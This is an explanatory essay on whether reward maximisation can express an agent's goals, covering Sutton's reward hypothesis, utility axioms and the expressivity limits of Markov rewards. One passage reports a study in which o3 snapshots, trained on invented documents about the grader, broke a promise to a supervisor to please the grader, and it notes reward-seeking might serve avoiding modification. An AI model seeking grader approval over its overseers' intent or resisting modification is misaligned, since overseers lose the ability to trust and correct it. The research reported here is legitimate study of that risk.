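# Reward maximisation as the basis of an agent's goals: the critiques and the alternatives

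## How a reward function states a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn what to do by acting and receiving feedback. The agent may be a robot, a chess program or a language model, and everything outside it counts as its environment. The feedback is a number called the reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible over time. A designer who wants a robot to walk can reward it in proportion to its forward motion. An agent that has to escape a maze is commonly given −1 for every step it spends inside. Chess programs usually get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These rewards define success, but the agent has to learn how to walk, escape or win.

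Researchers disagree about whether a reward function is a good way to state a goal. Some hold that any genuine goal can be expressed as a reward. Others reply that certain goals can't be, or that reducing a goal to one number discards information the agent will need later. Much of the dispute is mathematical, so following it requires some vocabulary.

### The formal model

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, a = π(s). A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A reward of this form is called a Markov reward because it ignores all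 earlier history, and several of the later arguments depend on that restriction.

The agent maximises a sum of these numbers, usually with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes the sum, or return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as a survival rate, with a probability of 1 − γ that the whole interaction stops at the next step.

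The value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy: V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]. For the best policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

with the sum running over the possible next states. In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads. The equation cuts a long problem into one-step problems. If the MDP is small and known, a computer can solve it by working through a table of states. Usually the agent knows neither P nor R and has to estimate values from experience, for instance by nudging V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after every step it takes.

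Planning one step at a time is slow, so researchers also use options. An option o = (π, β) is a policy π together with a stopping rule β, where β(s) is the probability of stopping in state s. For example, "walk to the kitchen" is an option. The agent follows one option until it stops, then picks another, so a long plan becomes a short sequence of options.

### A parcel and a vase

A robot has to deliver a parcel inside a house, and it can choose between two routes. The short one takes two steps and passes a vase. With probability 0.9 the robot delivers at step 2; with probability 0.1 the run ends at step 2 with a broken vase and no delivery. The long route takes four steps, stays clear of the vase and always ends in a delivery. Delivery pays 1, breakage costs c, nothing else pays anything, and γ is 0.9. The robot collects its number in the final state, so an outcome at step k carries the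 weight 0.9ᵏ. (Some textbooks start the count one step later. That scales both values by the same factor and leaves the comparison alone.)

The values at the start are then

short route: 0.9² × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × c) = 0.81 × (0.9 − 0.1c)

long route: 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.6561

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | probability 0.9, at step 2 | certain, at step 4 |
| Broken vase | probability 0.1, at step 2 | never |
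| Value if c = 0 | 0.729 | 0.6561 |
| Value if c = 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| Value if c = 3 | 0.486 | 0.6561 |

If breaking a vase carries no penalty, the robot should take the short route. If the penalty equals the reward for three deliveries, the long route is clearly better. At c = 0.9, the bracket in the first formula comes to 0.81 and the two routes have equal value, although only the short route breaks vases, on one run in ten.

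The Bellman equation reduces each route to a single value, which hides the difference between them. One step before the end of the short route, the robot's position is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.729. One step into the long route, with three still to go, its position is worth 0.9³, which is also 0.729. At the start, the equation compares only these two equal values. The first accounts for the risk to the vase and the second for the extra walking, but neither can be recovered from the numbers.

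A defender of reward can fairly reply that the designer chose this tie, since setting the breakage penalty c at 0.9 means treating a 10% risk to the vase as worth two saved steps, and that a designer who finds this shocking should raise c. But the trade-off also depends on γ, because the routes tie whenever c = 9 − 10γ². With γ at 0.8, the robot will risk the vase until the penalty exceeds the reward for 2.6 deliveries. With γ at 0.95, it takes the long route even when there is no penalty. A designer who lowers γ only to make the robot hurry therefore also makes it more willing to risk the vase, perhaps without noticing.

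### The reward hypothesis

The general claim behind this is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In the parcel example, using a single number puts deliveries and vases on the same scale. Taking the expectation means that a 10% chance of breakage counts as a tenth of a breakage. Taking the total means that rewards at different times are added together, after any discounting.

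Reward in this sense is not a feeling. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a public conversation between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. The reward lies in the achievement, even though the training hurts. Sutton's hypothesis also differs from the newer slogan "reward is enough", which David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. Sutton's hypothesis is about what goals are, while "reward is enough" is about intelligence, and holds that its various abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One could accept that every goal has a reward function and still doubt that maximising reward would produce perception, language or social skill.

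### Three roles of reward

People use the word "reward" to mean a designer's statement of a goal, a signal that drives training, or something a trained agent pursues. In arguments about reward, they often slip from one meaning to another.

A designer uses a reward function to state a goal for a learner. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to do a task such as balancing a pole or reaching a won position in chess. Alice has to translate the task into a reward signal, and Bob learns from that signal alone. She can translate it badly. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Bowling and colleagues add a case without a designer, in which the preferences are the agent's own and it can compute the reward from its own observations. They call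 these goals subjective and the designer's goals objective.

As a training signal, reward is one input to a procedure that changes the agent. In the widely used policy-gradient methods, the procedure adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people infer far too much about an agent's goals from this. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to press the button. Turner adds that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness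 and animals do not on the whole pursue it. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient training without a learned model of the environment, and concedes that starting from a pretrained language model might make a difference that the essay does not analyse.

That concession matters more now than it did in 2022, because a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models come to pursue the grader's approval. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does what it thinks the grader rewards, as long as the two agree. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of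 each snapshot on invented documents, one set implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

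A trained model can therefore come to act on reward, or at least on the grader's approval, and in this run the tendency grew as training went on. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which was against the idea that agents will come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' method picks up models that value reward in that way, but also models that seek the grader's approval as a means to some other end, such as avoiding modification, and they do not try to separate the two. Why the tendency appears in some training runs and not in others is an open problem. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes it more likely.

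In the parcel robot example, the three roles are easy to distinguish. The designer writes c = 0.9. The training procedure uses the resulting numbers to adjust the robot's parameters. The finished robot may then aim at delivered parcels, at short corridors, or at whatever it believes the scoring system checks. One could test this by convincing the robot that the scoring system also counts parcels left at a neighbour's door, then watching where it goes. A proof that some reward function captures a goal applies only to the designer's statement, so it doesn't guarantee what training on that reward will produce.

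### Two meanings of "reward-free"

The term "reward-free" causes similar confusion. It can describe an objective that contains no reward function, as it does in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025). The paper replaces R with a goal function and a constraint function, and its agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal without first violating a constraint. If breaking the vase is the violation, that probability is 1 for the long route and 0.9 for the short one, and nobody has to choose a penalty for breaking the vase. The method also keeps an option kernel for each option, which is a table of the probabilities that the option ends in each state at each time, by success or failure.

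"Reward-free" can also describe a way of learning, in which the agent explores before it has a task. Murphy describes a related problem, pure exploration, where an agent interacts with its environment to learn the underlying MDP and works out a policy only at the end. The parcel robot might spend a night mapping the corridors and receive the value of c in the morning. It would then maximise an ordinary reward. An agent that already had a complete map could still plan with Ringstrom and Schrater's objective, so evidence for one kind of reward-free method is not evidence for the other.

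### What is in dispute

Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, even in finite environments. They also gave an efficient procedure that decides whether a particular task has a suitable reward and constructs one if it does. Bowling and colleagues studied preferences and found that a Markov reward can express them exactly when they obey five axioms. Whether a Markov reward can express every reasonable goal therefore depends on whether reasonable goals always obey those axioms.

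Even a clear yes would not settle whether maximising reward is a good way to build an agent. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that it conflicts with three properties an agent needs in a large and changing world: compositionality, so that solutions to parts combine into a solution to the whole; modularity, so that one part can change without recomputing the rest; and interpretability, here meaning that the agent's plans show which events it may cause, and when. The tie at 0.6561 illustrates their objection on a small scale. The owner cannot tell from that number how likely the vase is to break, and if the owner buys a more expensive vase, the robot has to recompute its values although the house has not changed. One reply is that the robot can keep a model of the house alongside its values and consult that. The strength of the objection then depends largely on whether these problems come from maximising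 reward itself or only from keeping the values and discarding everything else.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat the reward hypothesis as an assumption that frames most work in the field. They ask their colleagues to stay open to other ways to state goals, such as constraints, logical formulas and measures of risk, but they do not propose to abandon reward. For the parcel robot, a constraint might cap the chance of breakage at 5%, which rules out the short route however much anyone values speed. A logical formula might require the robot to deliver the parcel and never break the vase. The two sides disagree about whether rules like these are real alternatives or the same reward in different notation.

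## The case for reward as a general language of goals

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, argue for reward mostly by example. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the robot can keep searching, wait for people to bring it cans, or return to its charger. The designer doesn't tell it which to do. The best choice depends on how quickly searching drains the battery and how many cans are lying around, and the robot can learn both from experience. Sutton and Barto's rule is that reward should state what the designer wants, while knowledge of how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, such as in the robot's initial policy. They acknowledge that a single number might seem a limiting way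 to state a goal, but say it has proved flexible in practice.

Examples can't establish a claim about all goals, though. The claim can be made trivially true, because any behaviour maximises a reward that is given for exactly that behaviour. Defenders of reward have gone further, with an argument about what pursuing reward would produce and theorems about which preferences a reward can represent.

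### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the point about invented rewards and goes further. It claims that an agent in a rich enough environment would develop perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities people associate with intelligence in order to maximise a single simple reward. One of its examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to reduce its hunger. To do that in a real wood, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. The paper's most extreme example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. Doing this very well might involve understanding tides, persuading people to help, quarrying new pebbles or building a corporation.

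Sutton is one of the four authors, but the claim doesn't depend on his earlier hypothesis. The pebble argument needs only one reward, so someone who thinks some goals can't be expressed as rewards could still accept it. Bowling and colleagues combine Sutton's hypothesis with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal can be expressed as a reward, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

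Silver and colleagues cite the board game Go as evidence. Researchers used to study openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, rewarded only for the final result of each game, learned all of these abilities together, along with some new openings. Go is a favourable case, because the rules are exact and a program can play itself millions of times. Silver and colleagues conjecture that trial-and-error learning would also work in environments as complex as the natural world, but they give no guarantee about how much experience it would take. They also think the obvious alternatives fall short, because a system that only predicts has no principle for choosing actions, and one that only imitates people is limited to what people already do.

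Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents like AlphaZero had not moved from simulated games to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and most of them seem ill-defined. Models trained on human text had come to handle a wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton expect progress from human text to run out, and want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning based on the consequences of the agent's actions. At present, a human rater often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent can't discover a strategy that raters underestimate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would measure whether people liked the cake.

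Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement would suit a general assistant. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements according to what the user wants. A request to get fitter might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step count, and a request to learn Spanish might produce one based on exam results. Users then report how satisfied they are, and their reports are used to adjust the network. In the 2021 pebble example, almost any reward would do, because the question was whether intelligence would emerge. Helping a user learn Spanish requires the right reward, and much of the difficulty shifts to the network that picks it. Silver and Sutton say that feedback can often correct a bad choice, but they do not guarantee that it will.

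### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

None of this shows that goals in general can be expressed as a reward. Murphy points out that whether they can depends on what one means by a goal. The usual approach is to treat a goal as a set of preferences, which makes the question precise. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent preferences under uncertainty. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and imposed four conditions on those preferences. Choosing lunch at a café can illustrate all four.

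*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It rules out being unable to compare them. A person breaks this axiom if they cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine and a slightly higher salary for either would not settle the choice. Someone who was indifferent would choose the career with the higher salary.

*Transitivity* means that someone who prefers soup to a sandwich and a sandwich to salad also prefers soup to salad. Without it, a person's preferences can run in a circle, so they might pay a little for each swap and end up with their original lunch and less money.

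*Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same alternative is mixed into both. Suppose the kitchen may close early, in which case every customer gets crisps whatever they ordered. Somebody who prefers soup to a sandwich should order the soup, however likely the closure is. In symbols, A is at least as good as B if and only if A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as B with probability p and C otherwise. Economists were sceptical of this axiom for a long time, and several of the goals that are hard to express as reward violate it.

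*Continuity* means that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. If the customer prefers soup to a sandwich and a sandwich to crisps, there is some risk of getting crisps instead at which ordering the soup is as good as having the sandwich for certain. The axiom rules out outcomes so bad that no risk of them is acceptable. People who drive across town to save ten euros behave as continuity requires, since they accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash for a small gain.

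Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Once somebody picks a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale, the preferences determine all the other utilities.

Continuity also provides a way to find these numbers. Suppose that, for the owner of the parcel robot, a delivery is worth 1, leaving the parcel in place is worth 0, and a broken vase is worth −c. If the owner is indifferent between leaving the parcel in place and a gamble with a three in four chance of a delivery and a one in four chance of a broken vase, then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × c = 0, so c = 3. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine the penalty c, and the designer can find it by asking the owner instead of making it up.

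### From one utility to a reward at every step

This kind of utility is assigned to a whole outcome, whereas reinforcement learning gives a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by treating outcomes as histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and a transition t is one observation together with the action the agent then takes. A goal is a preference relation over lotteries of histories, defined without reference to a particular environment. The environment and the policy together determine which lottery the agent faces. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories is at least as good at every length from some point onwards.

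The four axioms already give every history h a utility u(h), and a reward follows at once. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. If the utility goes 0, 2, 1, 5 over three steps, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms therefore has a reward in this loose sense. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so whoever computes it needs a complete memory.

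For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with t added at the front. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition such that, whatever A and B are, these two lotteries are equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

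Less formally, starting with t shrinks the difference between any two futures by the same factor, γ(t).

Suppose that t is a step the parcel robot spends waiting in the hall, and that γ(t) is 0.9. For the owner, an immediate delivery is worth 1 and an immediate breakage −3. After a wait, they are worth 0.8 and −2.8. Waiting has reduced the gap between them from 4 to 3.6, which is nine tenths of 4. The probabilities in the axiom come to 10/19 and 9/19, and the two lotteries do turn out equal:

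| | With probability 10/19 | With probability 9/19 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait attached to delivery | wait, then deliver: 0.8 | break the vase: −3 | (8 − 27)/19 = −1 |
| Wait attached to breakage | wait, then break the vase: −2.8 | deliver: 1 | (−28 + 9)/19 = −1 |

With only two histories, this condition is weak, since any shrinkage of the gap defines some γ. The axiom becomes restrictive when the same γ has to work for every pair of futures. If waiting made the owner care less about vases but no less about parcels, no single γ would fit.

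Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility, with the empty history worth 0, that obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some reward r(t) and discount γ(t). The main step is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the transition t on its own. Apply the fifth axiom with h as one future and the empty history as the other, which gives

u(t·h)/(1 + γ) = r(t)/(1 + γ) + γu(h)/(1 + γ),

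and multiply through by 1 + γ. In the example, a wait alone is worth −0.1, so waiting and then delivering is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, as it should be. Bowling and colleagues also provide a formal version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject a premise.

In the theorem, the preferences also determine the discount factor γ, which designers often choose for convenience. Its value can differ from one transition to the next. For example, it might be 1 where delay doesn't matter and 0 where an episode ends.

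In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already derived a Markov reward from a more intuitive condition, that adding the same transition to the start of two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues show that this is essentially their fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on γ. Goals for which the past does change the ranking of futures therefore have no Markov reward unless the designer adds the relevant part of the past to the state. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the result also rests on two linking assumptions. One connects preferences over policies to preferences over outcomes, and the other connects values to preferences. Under some other links, a stream of rewards can express a goal such as keeping a total within a given range.

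### What the structure buys

The formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) has the same form as the Bellman equation, and this is much of the practical case for reward. When the past doesn't affect the ranking of futures, an agent can use dynamic programming to work out the best continuation from each state once and reuse it however it reached that state. A task with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies that fix one action per state. One pass of the Bellman equation over all the states takes about 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 multiplications, and with γ at 0.9 each pass removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so a hundred passes are plenty. For a goal without this structure, the agent might have to consider every history separately.

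When the agent has to learn from experience, reward works best where a machine can check the answer. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. Because that system checks each proof, a wrong one earns no reward, however persuasive it looks, and nobody has to read it. In 2024 AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in 2025 that a language model had developed advanced problem-solving strategies when researchers gave it the right incentives instead of teaching it how to solve the problems.

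Common practice breaks the axioms in one respect. Many algorithms choose actions at random, favouring the better ones, and add an "entropy bonus" that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0. A standard rule of this kind picks the better one 73% of the time, for an average of 0.73, and adds a bonus of 0.58. The total, 1.31, exceeds the value of either action, whereas independence requires a random mixture to be worth exactly its average. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes applying independence only to chance events, which the environment imposes on the agent, and not to the agent's own choices, because being able to choose may be worth something in itself. With further axioms for choices, Pitis derives both the random rule and the exact size of the bonus. One of these axioms requires the probability of choosing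 an action to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. Pitis concedes that this is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it, so this defence of the reward structure requires accepting more than the original axioms.

### Existence and construction

The researcher Eli Sennesh objects that theorems like these show that a reward exists but not how to find it. He raised this with the neuroscientist Adam Lowet in January 2026, at the last of a series of debates that Sensorimotor AI ran from the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley. Sennesh called the reward function a deus ex machina and said von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved that some function describes a coherent agent's behaviour, but had not shown how to construct that function or how a brain would implement it.

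Sennesh's objection is only partly right about Bowling and colleagues, because they give an algorithm. It sorts the possible transitions by preference, finds break-even gambles to turn the ranking into utilities, and calculates the discount by comparing a transition with the same transition taken twice. For the parcel robot, one wait is worth −0.1 and two waits are worth −0.19. The ratio is 1.9, and subtracting 1 gives γ = 0.9. (A transition worth exactly zero needs a different comparison.) The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of observation–action pairs, but that number can be enormous. A camera with a hundred black-and-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible images, and no owner could rank them. The algorithm also needs preferences that already satisfy the axioms, and someone who can answer questions about them. Animals can't answer such questions, so Sennesh's objection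 still applies to neuroscience.

Lowet replied that researchers do build value functions in engineering, and that the methods using them work very well. Building them also helps explain how an agent learns, as well as what it chooses. In his own work on the brain, summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), Lowet reports causal evidence that the brain computes a whole probability distribution of value. This supports the existence of a value signal in the brain, but a richer one than the single expected number in the theorems.

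Sennesh was happy to leave engineering to Lowet, but he objected that scientists need quantities with physical units. A reward defined only as whatever is higher when behaviour is better gives an experimenter nothing to measure, he argued. In the series' opening debate, the subject of Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1*, he had suggested minimising the distance to an optimal trajectory instead of maximising reward. In the final session he offered an alternative from foraging, in which part of the brain estimates the net energy an animal gains per unit of time. The moderator said this sounded very much like a value function, and Sennesh agreed. By then he was asking for a value function with units, a much smaller demand than abolishing value functions. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that even policy-gradient methods need an explicit representation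 of value to learn, though they can act without one.

Lowet himself estimated that standard reinforcement learning explains only 10 to 20% of biological behaviour, but he thought it achieved more in engineering. In fields such as coding and mathematics, he said, pre-training takes a model to 50% and reinforcement learning takes it to 90%, provided that a machine can verify the answers and the model already solves the task occasionally. He also credited simple reinforcement learning algorithms, combined with more computing power and better simulators, for two-legged robots that can now walk over uneven ground. Another participant, Fritz Sommer, thought that such successes look larger than they are because people define narrow tasks with clean rewards. In those tasks somebody has already found the reward, which is the step that Sennesh thinks the theorem leaves out.

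## Goals that a scalar reward cannot express

The easiest test of whether a reward expresses a goal is whether it makes one chosen policy optimal. A Markov reward can nearly always do this. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this construction to show that every policy with one fixed action per state is optimal under some reward. They call this version of the question "rather trivial". To write such a reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the agent has little left to learn.

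No Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player may want to choose each move with probability one third. But a random mixture of actions is never worth more than the best action in it, so if the mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues use a harder test. The designer, Alice, divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and the reward must give every acceptable policy a higher value at the start than every unacceptable one. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also have equal value. The hardest test requires the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. Skalse and Abate prefer this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies it does find.

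### Keeping to one side

Suppose a robot walks back and forth between corridors A and B, and can keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it chooses as long as it is the same in both, so that people know where to expect it. If LR is the policy of keeping left in A and right in B, then LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not.

The robot's choice of side doesn't affect which corridor comes next. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is therefore 5.26 to A and 4.74 to B under every policy, and the values are

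V(LL) = 5.26 R(A, left) + 4.74 R(B, left)

V(RR) = 5.26 R(A, right) + 4.74 R(B, right)

V(LR) = 5.26 R(A, left) + 4.74 R(B, right)

V(RL) = 5.26 R(A, right) + 4.74 R(B, left)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL). If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand sum would be larger, so no Markov reward can separate the two pairs.

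Abel and colleagues prove that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor wouldn't help. If LL and RR were both optimal, LR and RL would be optimal too, because each takes its action in A from one optimal policy and its action in B from the other. If only RR were optimal, the robot could change LL into RR one action at a time without ever lowering the policy's value. The policy in between would be LR or RL, so at least one of them would be as good as LL or better. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, and the state records only the agent's position.

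A designer could avoid this problem by giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever it keeps left. The best policy is then LL, which is acceptable, and that is good enough for many purposes. But this reward gives LR a value of 5.26, RL 4.74 and RR zero, so it ranks RR last even though RR is also acceptable. If somebody leaves a cupboard on the left side of corridor B, the robot will keep left in A and right in B, although the owner would have wanted it to keep right in both.

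### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues' algorithm determines whether Alice's task has a Markov reward. For each policy, it computes the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses linear programming to look for the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

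The algorithm only has to make the acceptable policies beat the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any worse policy can be improved into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, and that series of changes has to pass through the fringe. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes Alice's list of acceptable policies, which can be very long. The speed also depends on allowing any number as a reward. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

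Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets passed the looser test, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, than passed the strict one. But random sets aren't a sample of what people want, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

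In another experiment, they computed a reward for two extremely cautious policies on a grid with a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. With this reward, a common learning algorithm quickly found one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. They point out that the computed reward already contains a lot of knowledge about the answer.

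### Giving the agent a memory

The corridor problem disappears if the robot remembers which side it took last. The designer adds that side to the state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot keeps to it. LL and RR now earn the full reward, LR and RL earn almost nothing, and the number of states has only doubled. A defender of reward can say that the original state left out something the owner cared about. Abel, Dabney and colleagues make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, where they suggest using their algorithm to detect a state description that is too poor for the task.

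Reward machines are a systematic way to add memory. Each one has a small set of stages, moves from one stage to the next as the agent makes progress, and gives a reward that depends on the stage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), for example, an agent in a simulated office has to complete several sub-tasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The stage shows which sub-tasks the agent has finished, which can't be worked out from its position. With the stage included in the state, ordinary learning algorithms work again.

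Somebody has to design the stages, and the environment needs a labelling function that signals events such as "the agent has reached the office". A robot with only a camera needs a detector for each event, and the detector's mistakes affect the robot's rewards. Ordinary reward machines give exact rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, using the example of a miner who gets about 1 for bringing gold to a market and about 1.1 for platinum.

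A designer who doesn't know which part of the past matters could make the reward depend on the whole history. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from such a reward, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are up to 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹, histories of ten steps. The agent would rarely see the same history twice, so it could no longer reuse what it had learned.

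### Several objectives

Silver and colleagues wrote in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, disputes this and argues that an agent with several separate rewards is a better basis for general intelligence. Its arguments draw on biology and safety as well as on what a reward can express.

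Skalse and Abate settled the mathematical part of the dispute. They studied rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several reward functions, and proved that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Silver and colleagues were therefore right only about weighted combinations. The result extends a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group.

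Strict priority, which Skalse and Abate call lexicographic, is one rule that a scalar reward cannot express. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot wants above all to keep the vase safe and cares about deliveries only when the risk to the vase is equal. With a breakage penalty of c = 1,000, the best policy is the long route, as the owner wishes. A robot that takes the long route but switches to the short one once in a thousand runs breaks a vase once in ten thousand. Its value is 0.999 × 0.6561 + 0.001 × 0.81 × (0.9 − 100), or about 0.58. A robot that never leaves its charger has a value of 0. The first robot has the higher value, but the owner prefers the second because it never puts the vase at risk. A higher penalty only lowers the risk at which this disagreement begins.

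This goal passes the easiest of the tests but fails the hardest, and it violates the continuity axiom. Few owners would really choose a motionless robot over a one in ten thousand risk to a vase. For the rest, a large penalty for breaking it is a reasonable approximation. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose in general when a single reward replaces a rule like this one.

Max-min rules, which score a policy by the objective it serves worst, are harder to dismiss because people use them to be fair. Suppose a robot can fetch one item, for either Ana or Ben. Tossing a coin gives each of them half an item on average, so a max-min rule scores the coin toss at ½ and either fixed choice at 0. A reward that gives w₁ for serving Ana and w₂ for serving Ben values the coin toss at the average of w₁ and w₂, so the toss can never score higher than the better fixed choice. If the robot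 fetches many items and the owner wants each day to be fair, it can remember whom it served last. But memory doesn't help when there is only one item and the owner cares about the odds, because a single outcome doesn't reveal whether the odds were fair.

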